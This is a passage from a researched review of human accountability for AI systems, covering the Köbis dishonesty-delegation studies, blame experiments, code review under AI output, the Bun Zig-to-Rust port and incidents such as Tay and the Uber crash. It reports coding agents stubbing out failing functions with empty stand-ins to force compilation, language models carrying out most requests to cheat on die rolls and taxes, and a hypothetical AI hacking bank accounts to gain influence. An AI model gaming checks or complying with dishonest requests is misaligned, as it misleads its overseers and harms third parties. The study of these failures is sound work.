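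*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) measured the effects of an obvious precaution, testing each update before keeping it. Safeguards halved the share of harmful updates that agents kept, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the share of improvements they missed rose from zero to 16.5%. If both percentages refer to the same set of decisions, the agents missed nearly three improvements for each harmful update they avoided. The checks were also unreliable, as their results matched an update's effect on new tasks only about 56% of the time. Average performance could rise while a few agents got much worse, so a developer who watched only the average would miss the decline.

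*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends rechecking an update whenever the agent reuses it, because a lesson that was safe in one setting may not be safe in another. It also recommends recording each change and the reason for accepting it, so that developers can see whether many small choices are adding up to drift. The agent can quarantine a doubtful update instead of accepting or deleting it. The developer still has to decide how many useful changes to give up for each harmful one avoided, and can be asked to justify that decision.

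## Experiments on how people instruct trained systems and assign blame

Developers' training choices affect how a model behaves, but the way people instruct a machine can also affect their own behavior. Someone who wants a machine to cheat has to spell out the cheating if the machine follows written rules, but with a trained machine they may only need to pick suitable examples or ask for a high profit.

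### Rules, examples and a dial

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether this difference matters. They used a task common in behavioural research on dishonesty. A participant sees a die roll and reports the number, and the researchers pay one cent per point reported, whatever the die showed. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported a six every time earned 60.

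In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported die rolls themselves, and the other three had a simple program report for them. Participants who wrote rules stated which number the program should report for each possible roll, so cheating meant writing a rule such as "if 1, report 6". Participants who trained the program chose one of three sets of example reports: one honest, one sometimes inflated and one always six. They saw only half of the reports in each set, because programmers rarely look through a whole dataset. The last group set a goal on a seven-position dial, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

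Study 2 repeated this with 801 people, but those in the three program groups could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half used the program whatever the method, although the researchers had expected the examples and the dial to attract more people than the rules. The Study 2 results below cover only those who used the program and the group that had no program.

| Method | Honest participants | 95% interval, Study 1 | 95% interval, Study 2 |
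|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Writing rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Choosing training data | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Setting a goal | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

These percentages allow only a rough comparison of the methods. The researchers counted people who used the dial as honest only if they chose the setting at the accuracy end. Random choice would make 14% of them honest, because the dial had seven settings, and 33% of those choosing among the three datasets. Some of the difference between 50% and 15% may therefore come from the number of options. But participants weren't choosing at random, since more than a quarter of those with the dial turned it all the way to profit. The main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

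### Plausible deniability

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. People are reluctant to lie even when nobody will find out, because they like to think of themselves as honest. It is hard to write "if 1, report 6" without noticing that this is a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell themselves, or anyone who asks, that they never told the machine to lie.

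It would be a poor excuse, because when the researchers asked a separate group what the program would do after training on each dataset, the most common answers were correct. Most participants therefore probably had a fair idea of what they would get. Even if people lose some control by training a machine, as Matthias thinks, these participants had enough to get the cheating they wanted, and the less explicit methods only spared them from having to ask for it. Many of them would be near the top of Hilbert's scale, which runs from purpose down to negligence.

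Deniability doesn't explain the whole effect, though. Written rules leave no room for it, yet honesty still fell from 95% to 75% when participants wrote them, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps a lie feels less like your own when a machine delivers it, or perhaps writing one dishonest rule is easier than reporting a six each time you see a low roll. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so the evidence for deniability is indirect.

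In a supplementary study, participants saw agents' past reports and then chose an agent to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A developer who keeps whichever version of a program scores best is in a similar position, and may not look closely at how that version got its score.

The participants were Americans recruited online, not engineers, and the most anyone could gain by cheating was 25 cents. Engineers have colleagues who may read their work and a reputation to lose, but they may also stand to gain much more. Other studies have linked cheating in this task to fare-dodging and dishonest selling, but I still wouldn't use the 15% to estimate how many developers would choose a dishonest objective. The ordering of the methods is more likely to apply to developers than the percentages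 are.

### Instructions in plain English

A prompt can be as vague as a dial setting, but people used prompts to request cheating less often. In Study 3, 390 people wrote instructions in English for a language model and for a human agent. Participants said they intended about 25% of the instructions as requests to cheat, which is close to the rate with written rules. Independent raters put the share at 40%, still below the rate with the dial. Participants did not request cheating significantly more often from machines than from people. Having to write a sentence may make it harder for people to avoid thinking about what they are requesting. However, these participants also reported rolls themselves and saw videos of honest and dishonest instructions, so the comparison with the earlier studies is rough.

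The human agents were much less likely than GPT-4 to carry out dishonest instructions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that people carried out 42% of the fully dishonest requests and GPT-4 carried out 93%, although the researchers paid the human agents to do what the writer of the instructions wanted. In Study 4, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it for a 35% "tax" that went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out 26% of the requests to declare nothing, compared with 61% for GPT-4. In this study, participants did ask machines to cheat slightly more than they asked humans to, intending machines to declare 82.9% of income on average and human agents 85.0%.

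A person asked to do a dishonest task may therefore refuse, and an employer loses this check by delegating to a machine that complies. The researchers tried to restore the check by adding a warning to the model's instructions. General reminders about fairness had little effect on three of the four models. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls worked best, but only at the end of the user's own message, where a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to put it.

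Köbis and colleagues ran the warning tests on die rolls in December 2024 and January 2025 with GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which newer models have since replaced. Current models may refuse more often, but that isn't a safe assumption, because GPT-4 was the oldest of the four and the easiest to deter. The results of Studies 1 and 2 are less dated because they concern people and didn't involve a language model.

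### Whom people blame when a machine chose the method

Plausible deniability is more useful to a cheat if other people accept the excuse. Experiments on blame give some evidence of whether people accept it, but the ones described here don't compare a trained machine with a programmed one that causes the same harm. They mostly vary how much the machine does on its own, which is related to whether it was trained but not the same, since a hand-written program can also run without supervision.

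Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about an AI system that made money for its user by hacking bank accounts. In one version, the user told it to hack the accounts. In another, the user asked only for money and the system chose the method. In the third, the system decided on its own to seek money to gain influence. About 50 people read each version and rated the system and the user separately from 0 to 100, so the two ratings did not have to add up to 100.

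| Version | Blame for the AI system | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose the goal, system chose the method | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| System chose both | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Leaving the method to the machine reduced the user's blame by 37 points. This seems to be what a person using Köbis's dial might hope for. However, the user in this story had an innocent goal and gave no sign of expecting a crime. People might be much less forgiving of a user who knew what the machine would probably do, as most of Köbis's participants seem to have.

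More surprisingly, participants blamed the machine equally in the last two versions, although a machine that forms its own plan to gain influence is far more alarming than one that picks a bad way to carry out a request. They seem to have cared mainly about who chose the harmful act. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the instruction and the person did the hacking. Participants consistently saw this person as more of a cause than the machine that did the hacking in the original version, so they weren't simply stricter with machines.

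When the story included a developer, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the loss, even though the developer had acted long before the hacking. Including the developer made them see the user as less of a cause, but did not reduce the role they assigned to the AI system. When the researchers split the system into a language model and the agent software that used it, participants saw the agent software as more of a cause than the model. Companies often build such software around somebody else's model, and this result suggests that the public might blame those companies before the model's developer.

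*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave an autonomous robot more blame or credit for a task than a non-autonomous one, even though its autonomous behaviour had not directly affected the task. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that people blame an AI system more when they see it as having a mind.

### Conflicting results

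Researchers disagree about whether people blame machines more or less than humans for the same mistake. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), 198 people read six stories about crashes, and those who read about a machine driver blamed it more than others blamed a human driver. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the human more when a human and a machine shared the driving and both made a mistake. These results may be compatible. People might blame a machine heavily for failing at its only job when it is the only driver, but still blame the human more when both had a chance to prevent the crash.

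The results for developers conflict too. Carro and Lagnado's participants thought the developer was an important cause. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites a study in which people blamed automation and its designers more harshly than they blamed human drivers for an equally serious crash. But in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment based on well-known AI failures. People judged the AI system more severely if it had violated a moral norm, but they did not judge its programmers, its users or the organisation behind it more severely. One possible reason is that Carro and Lagnado spelled out what the developer had contributed, whereas readers of a news report may have to imagine it.

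People may also judge blame and payment separately. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Lima and others in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

### Jurors who can't blame the machine

Nguyen and colleagues studied how jurors reassign blame they would have placed on an AI system, which a court can't find at fault. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases. In one case, a criminal used an AI system to clone a woman's voice from her online videos and fake her kidnapping, and her husband believed it and paid. Participants divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the system itself. The researchers then told them that the system could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

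In the first round, 36% of the jurors blamed the AI system. When the AI system was no longer an option, jurors often shifted its share of the blame to the user or the victim instead of entirely to the company that deployed it. This happened in between 27% and 73% of the relevant answers, depending on how the researchers counted.

Arithmetic may explain part of that. Suppose a juror first gives 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 20% to the user and 30% to the system. If she then removes the system's share and scales up the other three to make 100%, they become about 14%, 57% and 29%. The victim's share has risen by about four points, although she thinks no worse of the victim. Where a court reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, that rise would cost the victim about $4,000 on a $100,000 loss.

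The people nearest a machine can also get more blame than they should. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Nguyen and colleagues see a resemblance to their own results, which suggest how this misplaced blame could arise without anyone intending it.

Nearly two-thirds of the jurors gave the AI system no fault, which seems to contradict Carro and Lagnado's average of more than 70, but the two studies asked quite different questions. Nguyen and colleagues first taught the jurors legal tests, such as whether someone had been careless and whether the harm was foreseeable. The jurors also had a fixed total to divide, so blaming the machine more meant blaming somebody else less. People may well blame machines less when they have to apply a definition of fault.

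None of these experiments shows who deserves blame, which depends on what people knew and could have done. Most participants could be wrong about that. Carro and Lagnado's participants even rated the system that chose its own method as better able to foresee the outcome (68.9) than the user (42.3). Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would probably say these participants were judging the machine as if it were human.

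The results matter to any argument that relies on intuition, as Da Silva's definition of a responsibility gap does. Most of Nguyen's jurors found enough fault among the people and the company to account for the whole harm. This is some evidence against the idea that people usually can't place all the blame when an AI system causes harm, although all four cases included a user or a company that was fairly easy to criticise.

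### Whether developers learn less with an assistant

A developer who lets a language model write code may not have chosen the method but can still check the result, as Karpathy does. This check works only if the developer can tell when the code is wrong. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people acquire this ability when they learn with an AI assistant.

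In one experiment, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The quiz tested whether they could find errors, read code and explain the concepts. It did not test writing code, because an assistant can easily correct syntax errors.

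According to Anthropic, the programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%. The paper's figures give a slightly smaller difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The programmers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

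Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without the assistant learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The researchers also watched the screen recordings and grouped the programmers with the assistant by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
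| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The programmers who had the assistant find their errors did worst and were also the slowest. But only access to the assistant was randomised. The programmers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. The groups are also tiny, so these differences are weak evidence that developers should simply ask more questions.

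In the first two trial versions of that comparison, some people in the group without AI used it anyway, 35% in the first and about 25% in the second, even after stricter instructions. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment service and used screen recordings to check whether participants in that group were using AI.

The study also measured very little of what happens over a career, because the quiz immediately followed the tasks and the programmers had no reason to care about Trio afterwards. Anthropic calls them mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years, so the result doesn't only concern beginners. Shen and Tamkin didn't test coding agents, but they expect a greater loss with them, since agents now do much more of the work than the chat assistant did. That is plausible because a developer using an agent has even less reason to look at the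 code.

Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could request help from AI. People requested help more often when it cost less. Those who requested it did worse once it was gone, and people who put more effort into solving puzzles on their own improved more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in controlled experiments, people repeatedly perform better while using AI, but afterwards their ability to work without it is unchanged or worse. The outcome depends heavily on how people use the AI, and the paper doesn't claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

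If a developer misses a fault because they never learned how the code works, their ignorance may not excuse them. Like the drunk driver, they may have made an earlier choice that left them unable to prevent the harm. But a junior programmer has little choice if their employer sets deadlines they can meet only by using an assistant, and some of the blame would then fall on the employer.

The employer may not notice the problem. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, and linked their records to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Yao points out that programmers who use AI instead of practising can produce the same assisted work as those who use it while also practising, but with less skill of their own. The results are consistent with supervised contests admitting those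 who practise and screening out those who don't, though Yao couldn't assign people to either approach. Wu and colleagues similarly found that people's scores with AI led to overestimates of how well they would do without it. A manager who chooses code reviewers by their assisted output could therefore easily choose people who can't find the faults.

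## Studies of developers who train and supervise software

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment worked alone on assigned tasks. At work, developers inherit data and models from other teams, release products to customers, and pass their changes to colleagues for checking. Workplace studies are therefore better evidence of how much checking developers do and what they think they are accountable for, but weaker evidence of causes, because companies rarely randomly assign engineers to different ways of working.

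### Machine learning at Microsoft

Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, described how teams at Microsoft worked when training models was still a specialist job. They interviewed 14 people, mostly senior, and sent a questionnaire to 4,195 members of the company's AI mailing lists, and 551 replied. The teams' work had nine stages, from deciding what a model should do, through collecting, cleaning and labelling data, to training, testing and monitoring. Teams often had to return to an early stage after a poor result at a late one.

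New and experienced engineers alike ranked data as their biggest problem, whereas the need for education and training fell from joint first place among the least experienced to ninth among the most experienced. Engineers had good tools for recording every version of their code but nothing comparable for data, whose format could change many times a day. One team tagged each model with the data used to train it, and each dataset with its origin and the version of the code that extracted it. Without such a record, the makers of a spam filter that blocks a clinic's messages could hardly find the wrongly labelled message responsible.

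Engineers also found trained models harder to adapt than code. An engineer can change how a colleague's library behaves by copying it and editing a few lines, but can't usefully edit a model's weights by hand. Using the model on a new kind of input may mean gathering new data and retraining it, which many software engineers had never learned to do. Engineers are therefore less able to correct another team's model than another team's code.

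Finally, models that different teams meant to keep separate could affect one another during training and tuning, and improving one part could make the whole product worse. Two teams might each work carefully and still release a fault that neither team's tests would reveal.

These engineers did much more than Matthias's "creator" does. They kept some control through records, tests and monitoring, which took considerable effort. But only about 13% of those who received the questionnaire answered it, and they may well have been the more interested ones. A survey of difficulties also can't include faults that nobody noticed. Amershi and colleagues left Microsoft's principles on accountability outside the scope of their paper, so their results concern what engineers found hard, which may differ from what the engineers felt answerable for.

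### Whose job it is

In interviews reported in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers described their responsibility mostly as delivering a product that met the expectations of customers, colleagues and regulators. They thought of harm mainly as physical harm to people. They were committed to preventing it, but ultimately passed the main responsibility to their users. One developer of healthcare software, however, felt directly responsible for the well-being of some of its users.

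For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. Responsible AI guidelines include questions for engineers about how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often thought these questions were beyond their power or ability to answer, or weren't their responsibility.

Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that other people have made. A module is useful because its buyer doesn't need to know how it works and its maker doesn't need to know what the buyer will do with it. Engineers learn to respect that boundary as good practice, and it also gives them a natural place to stop asking questions. Summarizing the research, Widder (2023) writes that people disavow accountability for ethical questions when answering them would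 require looking closely at earlier components or later uses. With the mail filter, the person who collects the messages might not know that a provider will delete whatever the filter flags, and the provider might not know that the collection contains hardly any mail from clinics.

The Microsoft study makes this attitude harder to defend. If models affect one another across team boundaries, an engineer who looks only at their own module will miss some of the faults they helped cause.

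The engineers may still have had some control. Some could have asked where a dataset came from and didn't, while others published a component that anyone could download and couldn't know what strangers would do with it. The first group would have a poor excuse under Hilbert's test of foreseeable harm, and the second a better one. Interviews record what people believe about their duties, so they can't show which engineers were right, and 27 interviews can't show how common the belief is.

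Later work on supply chains mostly extends this account. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) repeats the finding that people accept responsibility only for the components they directly control, and may ignore harms elsewhere. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), the companies in a chain keep so few common records that it is hard to find where a failure occurred or who can repair it, and each company can plausibly blame another. This is the long-standing problem of many hands, here among companies linked by contracts.

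One proposed remedy is to assign the checking before anyone builds the system. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) has analysts fill in a table that matches each pattern of system behaviour with a human role. The analysts write a requirement for human oversight, as they would for security, wherever nobody has both decisive control over the outcome and enough understanding of it. In a trial, experts rated the resulting requirements higher than those from a standard method on six of seven quality measures. Most of the participants were students, and nobody had tried the method on a real industrial project, so the trial is evidence that the method produces better documents but does not yet show that it improves oversight.

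### A company that doubled its output

Developers who direct coding agents can usually read the code, unlike the weights of a model, but there may be far too much of it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers the target of doubling the number of pull requests they merged within twelve months by using AI. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes for the shared code, and colleagues traditionally read it before somebody merges it. The company supplied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 but took no part in the analysis.

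By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as written by AI. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using it, and subtracted changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5, but this is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't explain the increase.

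The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, because more people were also contributing. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

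These percentages understate the change, because they apply to a much larger total. If the shares and the totals refer to the same months, every 100 pull requests in early 2025 had become 310 by April 2026, divided roughly like this:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
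| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold, and the number approved without comment nearly tripled.

The code did not obviously get worse. A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, usually because something went wrong, and reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same repository than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Reverts also depend on somebody noticing a fault, so if fewer people read the code, they may find fewer faults even when more exist. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests as a whole, and the researchers couldn't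 tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision. The changes seem to have been waiting in a queue for people, and the company shortened the queue by letting some changes skip human review.

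A reviewer who approves a change without comment becomes accountable for it, whether they read every line or only glanced at the title, and the company's records look the same either way. With twice as many changes to approve, a reviewer could easily end up in Elish's moral crumple zone. Whoever set the target shares the responsibility, because the target counted merged pull requests but not how carefully anyone read them, much as the objective of Matthias's elevator left out the longest wait. As a remedy, He and colleagues recommend setting targets for review too, and deciding in advance which changes may skip a human reader. Someone would then have made that decision openly and could be asked to defend it.

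### What an approval records

This was one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools and many new repositories, so its results may not be typical. Public repositories give a broader view but less detail about the people involved.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in popular open-source projects. About 61% had no recorded review. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the agents' pull requests. But a maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without writing anything, so people may have checked some of the pull requests that have no recorded review.

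*On Autopilot?* (2026) compares contributors by how much of a project's code they already owned. Newcomers' changes took longer to get approved when people worked without AI, but when they worked with AI, changes from contributors with little ownership were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, even though these contributors were the least likely to know the code. They may have been doing simpler tasks, a possibility the researchers suggest studying next.

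The developers of AI systems review more of their code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories from 224 organisations and counts a change as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it. The review rate stayed at about 80% for changes with no sign of AI and was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among contributors that the study calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. However, it had been only about 50% for the same kind of contributor in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so some of these people were evidently working with little review already.

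Surveys can help explain why a reviewer approved something, which repository records can't. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers reported using AI to understand a pull request or guide their review of it. Between 39% and 46% had AI draft comments that they then checked, and between 13% and 23% let it comment on its own. Reviewing with AI did not eliminate the difficulties with volume, and the interviews suggest that developers turned to it because they already had too much to read.

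The survey can't show how much independence these reviewers lose by starting from a model's explanation, because developers can report how they review but not which faults they missed. Findings differ even on a measure as basic as the number of review rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code, whereas He and colleagues found no difference.

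More reading would not solve every problem either. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that in a large organisation's code neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system. Reviewers can judge only the evidence that the surrounding tools have kept. Jarmak also distinguishes an advisory review, where a rejected change can still go ahead, from a gate, which blocks it. A developer with only an advisory role therefore has very little control.

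### A million lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and that many developers use to build and test software. In May 2026, he supervised AI agents as they translated Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Programmers using Zig must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused a steady stream of crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes before the program can run.

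The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the port took 11 days, or about 48,700 lines a day. At an illustrative rate of 400 lines an hour, a person would need about 122 hours to read one day's worth. The final change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take the same reader about 2,500 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. At the busiest point, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute.

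Sumner therefore had to get most of his assurance from something other than reading the code, as he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Before any translation began, he spent about three hours with Claude working out how Zig patterns should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then listed how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory, and he read both documents. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

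Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults. These reviewers saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to another part of the program to close later, but Rust would have released that memory first. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing agent caught the error.

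The next check was compilation, which produced about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix. At this stage Sumner wanted everything to compile, and some agents achieved this by replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Others wrote long comments to justify awkward workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and says the problem stopped within a few hours. He preferred correcting the instructions to repairing the code himself, because a better instruction affected everything the agents wrote afterwards.

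Bun's existing tests were probably the most important safeguard. They were in TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without translation. On Linux they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port only after every test passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had deleted or skipped any. He also tried the program by hand and read a lot of the code beside the original. After merging, the team added repeated security reviews by AI and continuous fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it breaks.

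The port still introduced 19 known regressions, or things that used to work and no longer did. One came from a line that adds a file to a list and checks the result. The line looks almost identical in both languages, but it always runs in Zig and is left out of the released program in Rust. The file was therefore never added to the list, which broke live updating for some projects. A careful person comparing the two versions could easily have missed this.

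Another regression was much easier to see. An agent had set a size limit to 64 where the original used 2,048, and had noted in a comment that the number was a placeholder. This reduced the number of file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Anyone who read that line would have known it was unfinished, and a search of the code for placeholders might have found it. If a user lost work because of it, the fact that nobody could have read a million lines would be a weak excuse.

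Unlike most developers who direct agents, Sumner had an old program that defined the right answer to almost every question about the new one, and years of tests to compare the two. A team that asks agents for a new product has to decide what counts as correct as it goes along, without a million existing checks to rely on. Sumner's reviewing agents were Claude, like the agents they reviewed, so they may have shared blind spots, and the compiler and tests were probably more useful here than a third or fourth agent would have been.

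The account is Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used an Anthropic model that had not yet been released. His estimate that three engineers would have needed about a year for the port is an informed guess. The agents' work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. In July, the programmer Willison (2026) independently confirmed part of the account by searching his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and finding the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun. This shows that the port was in wide use, but not how many faults remained.

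Sumner never read all of the code, but he merged it himself and can explain which checks he relied on, which faults got past them and how his team fixed each one. That covers most of what he must do to be accountable for it.

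## Incident reports and what they trace back to developers

Sumner chose to explain which faults got past his checks. When software kills someone, flatters millions of people or breaks into another company, outsiders want the same kind of explanation, but the developer has more to lose by giving it. Accounts of real incidents are still the best evidence of whether and when somebody could have prevented the harm.

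### A chatbot that learned from strangers

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and learned from what they wrote. Some users deliberately got it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. A Microsoft vice-president apologised and accepted responsibility for not foreseeing the attack.

Tay resembles Matthias's examples because it kept learning after release and nobody at Microsoft chose its messages. But Microsoft did choose to let anonymous strangers teach it. Anyone familiar with Twitter could have predicted that some users would abuse this, even though Microsoft couldn't have predicted the particular messages. Those users deserve blame too, much like the saboteur in Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's example, though Microsoft had failed to guard against them.

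### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency, investigated the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. KQED reported that it classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the finding that Uber's design "did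 not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact.

By then the car could no longer stop in time, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe. The company's stated reason, quoted in Torque News, was to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". At 43 mph, a car braking hard (at 7 metres per second squared) needs about 26 metres to stop, and Herzberg was about 22 metres away. By this rough calculation, immediate hard braking would have reduced the speed at impact to about 18 mph, instead of the actual 39 mph, and pedestrians are much more likely to survive a collision at the lower speed.

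Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. It made both available again after the crash, so a safer design had evidently been possible.

Connecticut Public (2018) quoted the investigators' preliminary finding that "all aspects of the self-driving system were operating normally". Developers train software for tasks such as recognising a person with a bicycle at night. Nobody could have predicted this sequence of misclassifications, but Uber expected its experimental software to make mistakes. People made the decisions about braking and Volvo's safety systems that left Vasquez as almost the only protection against those mistakes.

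She wasn't watching the road. She told investigators she had been monitoring the self-driving system's display, but video from inside the car showed her looking down towards her phone for long periods. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

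The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its drivers and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Green notes in *Death By Uber 1* that Vasquez had already driven 72 routine laps of the test circuit. The NTSB found that two other factors contributed. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk with drugs in her blood that can impair judgement, and Arizona's transport department had not supervised such tests enough.

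The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Green writes that Uber escaped all liability, although the company had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

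This outcome seems to fit Madeleine Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone well. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the automated system and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from older accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447, after which people focused on the operators' mistakes and paid less attention to the machines that had confused them.

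Vasquez had more control than the typical person in a moral crumple zone, who can barely influence what the machine does. She had a brake pedal, several seconds and one main duty, so some of the blame is fairly hers. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, and it could have made her failure less dangerous by putting a second person in the car, leaving Volvo's automatic braking on, or regularly reviewing video from its in-car cameras. The camera in her car recorded the evidence against her, and regular reviews might have revealed the problem earlier.

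### An update that flattered its users

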